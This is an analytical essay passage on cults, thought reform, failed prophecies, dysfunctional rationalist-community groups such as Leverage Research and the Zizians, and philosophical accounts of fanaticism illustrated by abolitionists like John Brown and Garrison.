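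## Cults: when one person or doctrine becomes the test of moral sight

If Schlesinger had openly opposed the Cuban invasion, he might have lost some influence, but he would have kept his home and most of his friends. In the groups that newspapers call cults, a member who disagrees can lose her home, work and friends at once. She may also decide that she disagrees because something is wrong with her. Naive realism makes that conclusion tempting because it implies that any decent person who looks will see the truth. A member who looks and can't see it then has to wonder whether she is decent.

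### The trouble with "cult" and "brainwashing"

"Cult" here means a group that tightly controls its members' beliefs and lives. Many scholars of religion avoid the word because people mostly use it for groups they already dislike, and because it covers both harmless eccentrics and murderers. They prefer "new religious movement", though that term doesn't fit groups that aren't religious. Its critics also say it obscures the control that former members complain about.

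The dispute over "brainwashing" is more about facts. Edward Hunter, an American journalist, popularised the word in 1950 to describe what the Chinese communists did to people's minds. By the 1970s, worried parents and some psychologists were using it to explain why young people joined groups such as the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this explanation by following about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops near London in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years, so the church's methods were hardly irresistible. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on persuasion in cults, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

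The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the idea, in which brainwashing explained why some members found it so hard to leave, not why they had joined. Barker's figures don't refute this, because they don't measure how hard it would have been for the few who stayed to leave.

### Lifton's four tests

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton gave the best-known description of such control in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese government's programme for remaking people's beliefs. He listed eight features of the places where it happened. Four of them bear directly on the claim to see moral truth, and Helen, an invented newcomer to Judith's campaign, can illustrate them. Helen has fought animal farming for thirty years. She saw that it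 was wrong long before anyone else in the group did, so Judith has good reason to respect her.

Lifton called one feature "sacred science". The group treats its doctrine as the ultimate moral truth and an exact science, so anyone who questions it seems both wicked and irrational. Suppose Helen teaches that every war in history grew out of the domination of animals. Judith saw a man kill piglets, but she has seen nothing that bears on the causes of wars. If she asks for evidence, the others think she is becoming less opposed to farming. Her certainty about the piglets now protects a theory of history that she has no particular reason to believe.

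Under the "demand for purity", the group divides everything into pure and impure and sets a standard that nobody can meet. Judith gives up leather, then honey, then Sunday lunch with her parents because they serve lamb. Each step may be defensible, but there is always another, so she always has something to feel guilty about. Whoever decides what counts as impure has a great deal of power over a conscientious person like Judith, because they can make her feel guilty or forgiven.

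Lifton's phrase "doctrine over person" means that when a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the member has to defer to the doctrine. One of his subjects, a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent, had worked in China for about twenty years before spending three and a half years in prison there. His cellmates and interrogators taught him to look at his past from "the people's standpoint", and he learned to describe ordinary conversations with friends as spying. In Judith's case, Helen teaches that keeping a pet is slavery. Judith looks at her sister's old dog asleep by the fire and sees a contented animal. Helen tells her that she sees it that way only because she hasn't yet freed herself from her upbringing.

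At nineteen, Judith trusted her own eyes over what nearly everyone had told her. Now she is supposed to distrust them because of what Helen tells her, and she may think of both as learning to see. Popper argued that people who believe in manifest truth keep needing an interpreter, and Helen has become that interpreter. It can be reasonable to defer to someone who sees more. A radiologist finds tumours that her patients can't see on the scan, and surgeons later find out whether the tumours were there. Helen's only check is whether people she has trained agree with her. She treats any disagreement from them as a fault in their sight, so it can't show that she was wrong.

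The last of the four is the "dispensing of existence", in which the group decides who has a right to exist. Lifton didn't usually mean this literally. The Chinese authorities held that "the people" had rights and "reactionaries" had none, although a reactionary could join the people by reforming. A member of such a group knows that her standing depends on what she believes. If Helen says that people who refuse to see have no claim on those who see, Judith needn't keep her word to the farmer, or answer when a friend who left the campaign rings.

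Naive realists usually blame outsiders' disagreement on ignorance or bad character, and they lose nothing by doing so. In a group like Helen's, each member has to explain her own disagreement the same way.

Lifton warned that no environment is completely totalist and that many moderate ones show some of these features. A strict monastery would have several of them. The pressures he described also didn't reliably and permanently change what people believed, and few of his Western subjects were still converts when he met them. The prisoners he studied couldn't leave. A group that members can leave needs them to want to stay, so a cause they sincerely believe in may matter more there than it did in a Chinese prison.

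### What happened when the flood didn't come

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter became famous for concluding that a leader who claims special sight can keep her followers even after a plain public mistake. For *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they and their paid observers secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages said that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers first. To prepare, her followers practised a password and removed all metal from their clothes.

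No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message, that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had been turning reporters away now rang the newspapers, and the most committed kept their faith. The psychologists explained this by what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, and winning converts makes it feel truer.

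In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Their theory required a group that hardly recruited before the prophecy failed and recruited eagerly afterwards. They wrote that apparently none of the fifty or more editors who received the first announcement of the flood had printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, wrote the announcement. He soon lost his university job for promoting her teachings too aggressively.

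The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counts this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to arrive, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book uses that visit to show how hard the group was working to win converts.

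The observers had also helped to produce what they observed. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was God's favourite son. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken made fun of her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered that he himself had cut every tie and turned his back on the world: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

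Her group soon broke up. In 1955 a flying saucer magazine reported that Martin said she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name. Her later followers compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, and Kelly found no description or defence of the prophecy in them.

Kelly's conclusion that every major claim in the book is false seems slightly too strong. He accepts that members stood by the new message for a few days. The group also broke up while the police were taking an interest in it and a court was considering whether Laughead was sane, so the failed prophecy wasn't the only pressure on them. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes the news site The Debrief, which reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older account. Even Riecken's meddling fits the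 theory's claim that believers need each other's support to withstand a failure, since Martin seems to have recovered because a man she revered told her he believed again.

Studies of other groups give little support to the idea that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit harder. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) reported that Pentecostals who had spent weeks in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster kept their faith but made no special effort to spread it. Kelly cites research showing that after failed predictions, Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less and a Baha'i sect lost members and enthusiasm.

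Scholars of religion more often accept a weaker claim, that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly disputes that too. Groups that collapse leave nobody to interview, so researchers mostly study the ones that lasted. Kelly says that of five groups J. Gordon Melton listed as survivors, two fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. Still, some groups do survive failed prophecies, as the Jehovah's Witnesses have done several times. Psychologists have since tested the theory of cognitive dissonance in many experiments on other subjects, so it doesn't depend on Martin's group.

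So failed predictions don't generally strengthen belief, though some believers find a way to keep most of it. Martin gave up the prediction but still claimed to receive messages, and she found new followers who accepted that claim. Belief in a leader's gift can apparently survive the failure of a prediction based on it. A moral leader is even less likely to be discredited this way, because her teachings don't predict an event on a set date. If Helen is wrong about pets, no such event will show everyone that she is.

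### Groups that set out to reason better

Many of Martin's followers believed in psychic messages before they met her, so they may have been easier to persuade than most people. Members of the rationalist community were trying to be much harder to persuade. The community formed around *The Sequences*, a series of blog posts on clear thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yet it has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, according to *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by Ozy Brennan that the magazine *Asterisk* published in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with these groups or others near them. Brennan is a rationalist, and some of the interviewees were former partners, so the accounts are unusually frank but may also be biased. The essay calls the worst groups "wildly dysfunctional" rather than cults, to avoid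 arguing about definitions.

Brennan thinks readers' expectations were part of the trouble. *The Sequences* seemed to promise that anyone who learned to think properly could become brilliant and happy and help decide humanity's future. People who arrived hoping for this found a friendly community whose methods were not much better than a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some kept looking for an authority who would perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving the world.

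Rationalists also admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning that they follow a belief to its conclusions and act on them. Brennan credits this habit with some successes, such as early warnings about Covid. But people who act on a new theory lack the past experience that supports conventional behavior, so they depend much more on the theory being right.

One of the groups, Leverage Research, had a theory of the mind called Connection Theory. Researchers charted how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what he "really" believed. Brennan mentions that a person who reported not loving his partner might end the relationship, when he had only noticed a passing irritation. This is close to Lifton's "doctrine over person", except that the member applies the doctrine to himself. He had used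 the theory to interpret a bad mood, though he may have felt that he had finally perceived his own mind directly.

Leverage later turned to bodywork, and then to the idea that mental processes can pass between people through tiny facial expressions. Researchers called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe that the occult could really influence the subconscious, and even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

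Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. So a doctrine can become the test even when no one leader is in charge of it. The teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds were harmed most, while teams with a practical goal, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal.

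Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp for the Burning Man festival in Nevada, and members credited him with the deepest understanding of its ideas. He taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. When an outsider was popular or respected, Dill would point out, or make up, ways that person exploited the weak. Members also described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs, but one of them thought this teaching had done the most harm, because it took so long to trust people again. Such a teaching is also useful to a leader, because members who see every outsider as a self-deceived exploiter have nobody to turn to for a second opinion about him.

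### The Zizians and the criminal cases

"Zizians" is a nickname for a loose set of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been part of the rationalist community. The people it refers to don't use the name, and they deny having a leader or being a group. Reporters have linked them to six violent deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Two of the dead were their own associates.

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from accusations. In Vermont, federal prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, after a traffic stop on 20 January 2025. Youngblut could face the death penalty. At the first hearing in over a year, on 28 September 2026, the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). In a July filing, the defence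 said there were reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

In June 2026, prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, Richard and Rita, on 31 December 2022, her thirtieth birthday. The district attorney said that if Zajko didn't fire the gun, she "was certainly aligned with those who did" (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, Associated Press). He doesn't believe she acted alone, but he acknowledged that investigators have no "smoking gun", as Barmann (2026) puts it in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*.

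LaSota's federal case in Maryland concerns guns, not any of the deaths. She will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). In California, prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of murdering Curtis Lind, a landlord who was the main witness in a case against several of LaSota's associates. Youngblut, Zajko and LaSota had not yet stood trial on these charges when the reports about them appeared, and Brennan also treats the accusation against Snyder as unproven.

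Elsewhere, however, Brennan writes as if the group's guilt were established, and says that its members became violent because they believed in an unusual decision theory (a theory of how to choose rationally) under which they should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy can deter threats, but only from people who know about it and would change their plans because of it. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten you if he knows you will fight back however much it harms you. But a landlord who has never heard of your policy will send the eviction notice anyway, and you then suffer the harm of fighting him without having deterred anyone.

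Brennan's evidence for this explanation is that the group had argued for the theory for years before any violence, which makes it plausible that the theory mattered. But the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that anything said about its inner life is speculative, which fits poorly with calling the evidence unequivocal. A trial might show what a defendant was thinking at the time, or that the defendant didn't commit the violence.

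### Isolation, leaders, drugs, illness and high stakes

According to Brennan, many academics treat the beliefs of such groups as secondary and attribute the harm to isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their own groups. Their firsthand experience gives this some weight. But people are often wrong about why they acted as they did, and it is probably less embarrassing to say one followed an idea too far than to say one was lonely and exhausted.

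A lot of evidence suggests that isolation contributes. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and got their meals, transport and therapy through work, so some of them were helpless when they left. Leverage's teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't warn the others. At Black Lotus, when a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others to discuss it with the follower. Even if three of them told Dill he was wrong, he could send the fourth, and the follower would hear only from someone who agreed with Dill. This is a more deliberate version of the self-censorship that Janis described. Isolation may be less important in Snyder's case, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, but Brennan doesn't know who else he was talking to.

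A dominant leader explains much of what went wrong at Black Lotus, where one member said the camp was wonderful when Dill wasn't there. It explains much less about Leverage if the former members are right that nobody in particular was to blame. Drugs were part of life at Black Lotus, and one interviewee described a typical cult as ten friends in a house with the curtains drawn and plenty of MDMA. The Zizians believed that half the brain could sleep while the other half stayed awake, and Brennan suspects that practising this made them reason worse. But many people take MDMA at festivals without joining a cult, and nobody measured the effect of the drugs or the sleep practice on these groups.

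Brennan says that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions. Some were mentally ill or traumatised, and others had no job or could barely afford a room in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such people are easier to mistreat and have fewer places to go if they leave. Transgender people were especially likely to join, which Brennan attributes to families cutting them off and to the difficulty of finding friends who accept them.

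Many rationalists also expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it. When the stakes are that high, someone can justify almost any sacrifice, and a person without useful skills may attach himself to any project that seems to help. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that this way of thinking makes small things seem enormous and enormous things seem ordinary, so that a gunfight can feel much like an argument about the dishes.

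Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, is the most useful comparison. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He lived with people who shared his beliefs, and on tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. By most of these explanations, he should have been in danger. But by Brennan's account, the people around him helped him learn useful skills, and he became less depressed and more settled. This is one man's memory of one house, and he may have been luckier or tougher than others. Still, it suggests that hardship and high stakes together aren't enough to produce a cult.

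Brennan thinks what people did all day made the difference. Blume could tell whether he was learning to program by checking whether his program ran. The members of the worst groups talked for hours about their own motives, and nothing outside the conversation could show them they had gone wrong. This explanation is plausible, but causation could also run the other way, because people who are already unwell or quarrelling may spend more time talking about their feelings and less on their work.

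### What moral certainty adds

Cults can isolate and exhaust people, as can bad employers and jealous husbands who make no claim to see moral truth. But in a cult, moral certainty also gives members their own reasons to put up with this treatment. If the cause outweighs everything else, a member can't easily object that she is giving up too much for it. Dill persuaded some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so any amount of their time or money was worth spending on his recovery. An interviewee summed up the problem with such arguments as "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot".

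It also changes what leaving means. Someone who gives up a chess club has lost interest in chess, but if Judith left Helen's campaign, both she and her friends would see it as abandoning the pigs. Since she believes that decent people see what Helen sees, she may take her wish to leave as a sign that she is becoming someone who doesn't.

But members of these groups needn't be certain of their own judgment. Brennan describes people who were sure that society was badly wrong but doubted that they could do better, so they looked for someone who could. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people at Leverage and among the Zizians, says of rationalists that they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". A naive realist who trusts her own moral sight might be difficult to recruit. It would be easier to recruit one who has begun to doubt her own sight but still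 believes that the moral truth is plain to anyone who sees clearly.

Nobody has measured how much more likely either kind of person is to join. Nearly everyone with strong moral convictions lives an ordinary life, as do nearly all vegans and most rationalists. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that rationalists have more dysfunctional groups than other people, and suspected that theirs are just more interesting to read about. Blume is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan says is a common career for a rationalist.

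## Fanaticism, extremism and the reformers who were right

Judith's neighbours could dismiss her by calling her a fanatic. Defenders of slavery said the same about abolitionists. In 1836 Senator John Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate that abolitionists were waging a war of "religious and political fanaticism". William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, had answered the charge twenty years earlier, telling the House of Commons that if feeling for the sufferings of others made him a fanatic, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large".

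The abolitionists were right about slavery, and many of them were certain of it. This is awkward for critics of moral certainty, because their criticism seems to imply that these abolitionists should have been less sure. Whether the abolitionists were fanatics depends on what fanaticism is, and philosophers disagree about that, including whether certainty is what makes it wrong.

### Certainty without reasons

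In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), Paul Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, finds much the same account of fanaticism in Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. On his reading, the fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, won't submit it to rational criticism, and thinks that something beyond reason, such as a revelation, supports it.

His main example is Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer whose case a Boston medical journal published in 1880. Freeman came to believe that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. He held a knife over his sleeping daughter for a long time, to give God a chance to stop him, and then killed her. He expected her to rise on the third day. When she didn't, he was untroubled, saying that a "day" in scripture could be any length. Freeman could still reason, and his point about scripture was quite clever, but he wouldn't let anything count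 against this one belief.

On this account, the grounds of a person's certainty matter more than its strength. Refusing to doubt that triangles have three sides doesn't make someone a fanatic. A football fan who riots after a match will probably admit, once he calms down, that he got carried away, whereas Kant's fanatic keeps insisting he was right because he has access to something higher. Judith comes close to this if she says that she saw the wrong and there is nothing more to discuss, but not if she explains what was wrong with killing the piglets that way, because the farmer can examine her explanation.

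Katsafanas objects that people can meet all three conditions and be harmless. Pope Francis called the revealed truths of his faith a "nonnegotiable inheritance", but he also condemned violence and preached toleration. Kant himself counted Taoist and Buddhist sages among the worst fanatics, although a man who sits in a dark room contemplating his own nothingness endangers nobody. Francis may be a poor example, because he might have meant only that nobody can reject these truths and remain a Catholic. But we can easily imagine someone like him who does meet the conditions. People fear fanatics for their intolerance, which the three conditions don't explain.

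### When disagreement feels like a threat

Katsafanas explains the intolerance by how fanatics relate to their values. A fanatic has at least one sacred value, which she refuses to trade or even weigh against ordinary goods. Many peaceful people do too, but the fanatic also needs the value to be sacred in order to keep her sense of self intact, an idea Katsafanas takes from Nietzsche. Most people can admit that they might have chosen another career or spouse and still be committed to the one they have. The fanatic can't think of her cause that way without feeling that she would lose her sense of self.

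The fanatic also feels that her value loses its standing when other people don't accept it. Katsafanas imagines Arthur, who holds traditional marriage sacred. Arthur doesn't expect same-sex weddings to stop any man from marrying a woman, but he thinks they make marriage itself less sacred. An environmentalist also wants other people to share her values, but for the practical reason that she can't protect the environment alone.

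The last feature is membership of a group defined by the sacred value. A member sees outsiders as a threat to the value, the group and herself, whereas someone who held the value alone might only grieve in private as the world abandoned it.

Judith could test herself by imagining that the farmer sells his pigs and nobody in the parish ever farms an animal again, but he still says there was nothing wrong with farming them. If she mainly cares about the pigs, she has what she wanted. If his opinion still feels like an attack, her value is probably fragile in Katsafanas's sense. Naive realism could make it more fragile, because she expects any decent person who looks to see what she saw, and one who looks and disagrees gives her reason to wonder whether she saw anything. A fanatic of this kind may be certain because she can't bear to doubt, like Dorothy Martin's follower Charles Laughead, who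 had given up too much for his belief in flying saucers to question it.

### Bad ideals, obsessions and emotions

Quassim Cassam, a philosopher at Warwick, argues in *Fanaticism* (2021) that what is wrong with fanatics lies partly in the ideals they serve. He starts from R. M. Hare's example of a Nazi who says that he himself should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. The Nazi is plainly not acting out of self-interest. Someone who tramples on others but would give up nothing of his own is only a bully. For Cassam, a full-blown fanatic would sacrifice both himself and other people to "perverted" ideals, meaning morally objectionable ones.

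Cassam also thinks that fanatics treat every compromise as a betrayal. People of principle refuse some compromises too, especially those the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls rotten, which set up or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Fanatics can't distinguish these from trivial compromises, such as one over the date of a meeting.

On Cassam's account, a fanatic must be certain, and that certainty must be spurious, like a Nazi's certainty about race. Someone who was just as certain of something true, with good reason, wouldn't count as a fanatic.

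In a later paper, *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) replies that we don't have one word for stubbornness in a good cause and another for stubbornness in a bad one. If two people think and behave alike but have different causes, we can say so without calling only one of them a fanatic. Cassam's definition is also little use for examining oneself. To apply it, Judith would first have to know whether her ideal was bad, and committed Nazis thought theirs was noble.

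The same paper discusses Heather Battaly's view that fanaticism is a passionate obsession that crowds out a person's other strong motives. On her view, one can be a fanatic about abolishing slavery, bird-watching or the New York Yankees, so whether fanaticism is bad depends on its object and effects. She doesn't require certainty, and a Yankees fanatic may well doubt that the team will win. Katsafanas objects that a starving man is obsessed with food, and many parents are obsessed with their children, but it would be odd to call them fanatics.

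Alessandra Tanesini, a philosopher at Cardiff, is more interested in where the commitment came from. In *Affective polarization, wholeheartedness, and fanaticism*, Tanesini (2025) argues that fanatics commit themselves wholeheartedly to values that they feel are in danger of becoming unintelligible. They chose those values because of an emotion or on the word of someone they trusted, not through reflection. She denies that this has to be a rational failing or a sign of moral sickness. That seems right, because an emotion can fit what caused it, as horror fits the killing of the piglets if anything does. But she thinks fanaticism often goes wrong, because people in hostile camps catch emotions from one another, and those emotions tend not to fit the facts.

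### Extreme views, methods and mindsets

In *Extremism*, Cassam distinguishes extreme views, extreme methods and an extremist mindset. A view is extreme if it is far from the middle of opinion, so the label is a poor guide to whether the view is true. Immediate abolition was an extreme view in the America of 1830 and is not one now. People can also use extreme methods to promote ordinary views, as when a government tortures prisoners to protect a popular policy. And a centrist can have an extremist mindset if he regards every concession as a betrayal and everyone to his left or right as corrupt.

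Judith's view is extreme, and burning the barn would be an extreme method. But neither would show that she is a naive realist, because that depends on how she thinks.

Researchers using surveys mostly measure how extreme people's views are, because they can ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right. In large German election surveys, people near either end had fewer mixed feelings about politicians and parties than people near the middle. In 2013 Kaitlin Toner and her colleagues found that Americans with extreme attitudes on either side were more likely to think their beliefs were superior to other people's, and Harris (2021) replicated the result.

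Ideology can be linked to greater certainty even among experts. In *Are economists overconfident?*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten analysed the opinions of 51 economists at seven elite American universities. Economists whose views followed an ideological pattern were more certain than their colleagues, but only on topics close to the dispute between free markets and government intervention.

The differences are much smaller when researchers measure how people respond to evidence. Bowes (2025) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design their studies together. Among 6,181 participants in the United States, general and social conservatives revised their beliefs slightly less in line with the evidence, with coefficients of only about 0.05. Extremism also mattered very little, and its effect depended on how the researchers measured it. So if all we know about Judith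 is that her views are extreme, we can infer almost nothing about how she would react to a new study of pig welfare.

Another weakness of comparisons with the middle is that not everyone there is a moderate. PsyPost's *Common left-right political scale masks anti-establishment views at the center* describes an analysis of Australian and American surveys. In the American survey, 1,818 of 8,280 people chose the midpoint of the left-right scale. Some people who choose the midpoint reject the whole political establishment, and they may be as certain as anyone at the ends. None of this research shows whether certainty pushes people towards extreme views or extreme views make them certain.

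### John Brown

John Brown held an extreme view for his time, used extreme methods and was right about slavery. In 1856, during the fighting over whether Kansas would allow slavery, he and his sons went to the homes of proslavery men, pretending to be lost travellers. They dragged five men outside, questioned them and hacked them to death with swords. Three years later he led a raid on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. Katsafanas counts eighteen dead. No uprising followed, and Virginia hanged him.

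When asked whether he considered himself an instrument in the hands of Providence, John Brown said he did. On the day of his execution, he handed his jailer a note saying he was now certain that the country's crimes would "never be purged away but by blood".

The accounts of fanaticism give different verdicts on him.

| Account | Part played by certainty | Was Brown a fanatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment | The fanatic is certain on grounds that reason can't examine | Yes about his mission, but not necessarily about slavery |
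| Cassam | The certainty must be spurious | Not a full-blown one, because his ideal was just |
| Battaly | None is required | Yes, though perhaps an admirable one |
| Tanesini | It matters less than how he came to his values | Only if emotion or testimony led him to them |
| Katsafanas | The fanatic needs to be certain | Only if mere disagreement threatened him |

Katsafanas thinks there are signs that Brown was a fanatic, though his argument doesn't depend on it. He mentions Brown's sense of being chosen, mental illness in Brown's family, and newspapers that called Brown mad. But these don't show that Brown had the fragile identity Katsafanas attributes to fanatics. The newspapers had political reasons to call him mad. He also wasn't obviously imagining threats, since pro-slavery men had attacked the anti-slavery town of Lawrence days before the killings in Kansas.

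Cassam's definition doesn't excuse what Brown did that night, though it may seem too kind to him. Cassam can say that Brown wasn't a fanatic and still condemn the killings, just as one can think a thief wasn't greedy and still think he shouldn't have stolen.

It helps to separate the things Brown was certain about. He believed that slavery was an abomination, and he was right. He also believed that only violence could end it, which may have been true in the United States. But he also thought that he was entitled to kill those five men, that God had chosen him, and that a raid by about twenty men would set off an uprising. He was wrong about the raid, and his being right about slavery is no evidence for his other beliefs. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and was as sure as Brown that it was wrong, refused to join the raid because he expected it to fail.

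### Devotion and fanaticism

Many admirable people are as committed, certain and ready to make sacrifices as fanatics. Katsafanas mentions Nelson Mandela as an example, and argues that we should call such people devoted and keep the word "fanatic" for those whose devotion has gone wrong.

Katsafanas defines a devoted person as someone who has a commitment that no argument would dislodge and who is disposed to keep it that way. She may listen to objections and find some of them hard to answer, but her commitment doesn't depend on answering them. Many people love their children like this. A fanatic also has an exaggerated sense of threat, and feels attacked merely because others disagree or are devoted to something else. Unlike a devoted environmentalist, a fanatical one can't accept that her friend gives all her time to prison reform. Katsafanas compares the fanatic to a man who loves his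 wife and also needs everyone to agree that she is the best woman in the world.

Responding to a real threat doesn't count as fanaticism, so abolitionists could fight slavery fiercely without being fanatics. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, is a much clearer case of a fanatic. He left a 1,518-page manifesto claiming that Islam, feminism and multiculturalism threatened the nationalist values he held sacred.

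Katsafanas agrees with Battaly that fanaticism can do good, but argues that devotion would do the same good with less danger. He thinks fanatical movements for liberation easily become oppressive, as the French Revolution did in the Terror. Battaly could reply that a fanatic will sometimes achieve what a merely devoted person won't. Katsafanas says she would need a substantial argument for this, but he has no evidence that devotion always suffices.

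The distinction explains why certainty needn't make people intolerant, but people who are certain and tolerant can still be wrong. Katsafanas accepts that people can be devoted to terrible ideals. A slaveholder could have been devoted to slavery in Katsafanas's sense, unmoved by any argument against it yet tolerant of Quakers who disagreed. If Judith is wrong about farming, devotion may keep her from hating the farmer, but it will also keep her from discovering her mistake.

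Some people also seem to want a cause before they have found one. Katsafanas (2022), in *Philosophy of Devotion*, describes Julia Hill, who nearly died in a car crash, decided that her life had been out of balance, and soon afterwards spent 738 days in a Californian redwood to stop a company from felling it. He also describes three London schoolgirls who left comfortable lives in 2015 to join Islamic State. One of the more than 2,000 military veterans who went to support protesters against an oil pipeline at Standing Rock said, "You might as well die for something that means something". These people explained their actions partly by their need for a cause, though that doesn't make their causes equally good or bad. But if Judith was looking for a purpose at nineteen, she has another reason to check whether the wrong she saw is serious enough to justify the purpose it gave her.

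### Garrison's kind of certainty

William Lloyd Garrison led the radical wing of the American abolitionists, some of whom proudly called themselves fanatics. In the first issue of his newspaper, in 1831, he promised that he would "not retreat a single inch". The political scientist Joel Olson, whom Cassam criticises, argues that such fanaticism is a strategy rather than a character defect. It divides people into friends and enemies of a cause so that those in between have to choose. His example is Stephen Foster, one of Garrison's allies, who stood up uninvited at a meeting in 1842 and lectured it about slavery. People threw him down a flight of stairs. He then went to lecture somewhere else and was attacked again.

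Cassam answers that Foster and Garrison were radicals. They wanted sweeping change quickly and ignored the usual ways of getting it, but that doesn't make someone a fanatic. Drawing on the historian Aileen Kraditor, Cassam points out that Garrison admitted when he was unsure of his opinions and invited discussion that might change his mind. Garrison wanted anti-slavery societies to accept members of every religious and political view. He was a pacifist, and was willing to work with people who disagreed with him as long as he didn't have to give up a principle. Even his refusal to water down his demand for immediate emancipation was partly tactical, because the more he asked for, the more others would have to concede to meet him halfway.

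Cassam is persuasive about Garrison's character but makes him sound more doubtful than he was. Garrison was certain that slavery was wrong, though he was open to argument about a good deal else. He also seems to have been a naive realist of a hopeful kind. According to Kraditor, he thought that even the worst slaveholder's conscience would awaken if enough of the truth reached him. People who go to a peace meeting to explain how things really are make the same assumption. It supported Garrison's pacifism, since there is no need to kill a man who only needs to hear the truth. This makes him an important exception to the idea that naive realism leads to force. But slaveholders heard a great deal of the truth and mostly kept their slaves, and when the Civil War came, Garrison supported it.

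Wilberforce made more compromises. He and his allies attacked the slave trade first because Parliament wasn't ready to abolish slavery itself. He joked that if sympathy made someone a fanatic, then he was one, but he wasn't admitting that he was closed to argument.

### Whether abolition needed people who wouldn't doubt

The historian Christopher Brown argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that there was no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery before the British one of the eighteenth century, although people in many civilisations had questioned slavery and slaves had periodically rebelled. If abolition had been bound to happen, we would expect several independent movements. There was only one, which suggests that abolition might never have happened without the people who started it.

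Early opponents of slavery had nearly everyone against them. Sidgwick's test would have let them discount the slaveholders, who profited from slavery, but many of the people who disagreed with them owned no slaves. A modest person in London in 1780 could have decided that so many bishops and philosophers were unlikely to be wrong, and stopped opposing slavery. The Templeton Foundation's *Devotion without fanaticism* describes this as a general danger, since certainty often doesn't survive serious reflection and commitment can waver without it.

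Moderation has also harmed people. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery but thought that freeing everyone at once would ruin the slaveholders and the economy, so he proposed a long transition that would have kept most people born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and required most of the people it freed to keep working for them, largely unpaid, for several more years. Cassam asks why anyone should have balanced the interests of slaves against those of their owners at all. He doesn't think this justifies fanaticism, but he thinks moderates can make a serious injustice harder to end.

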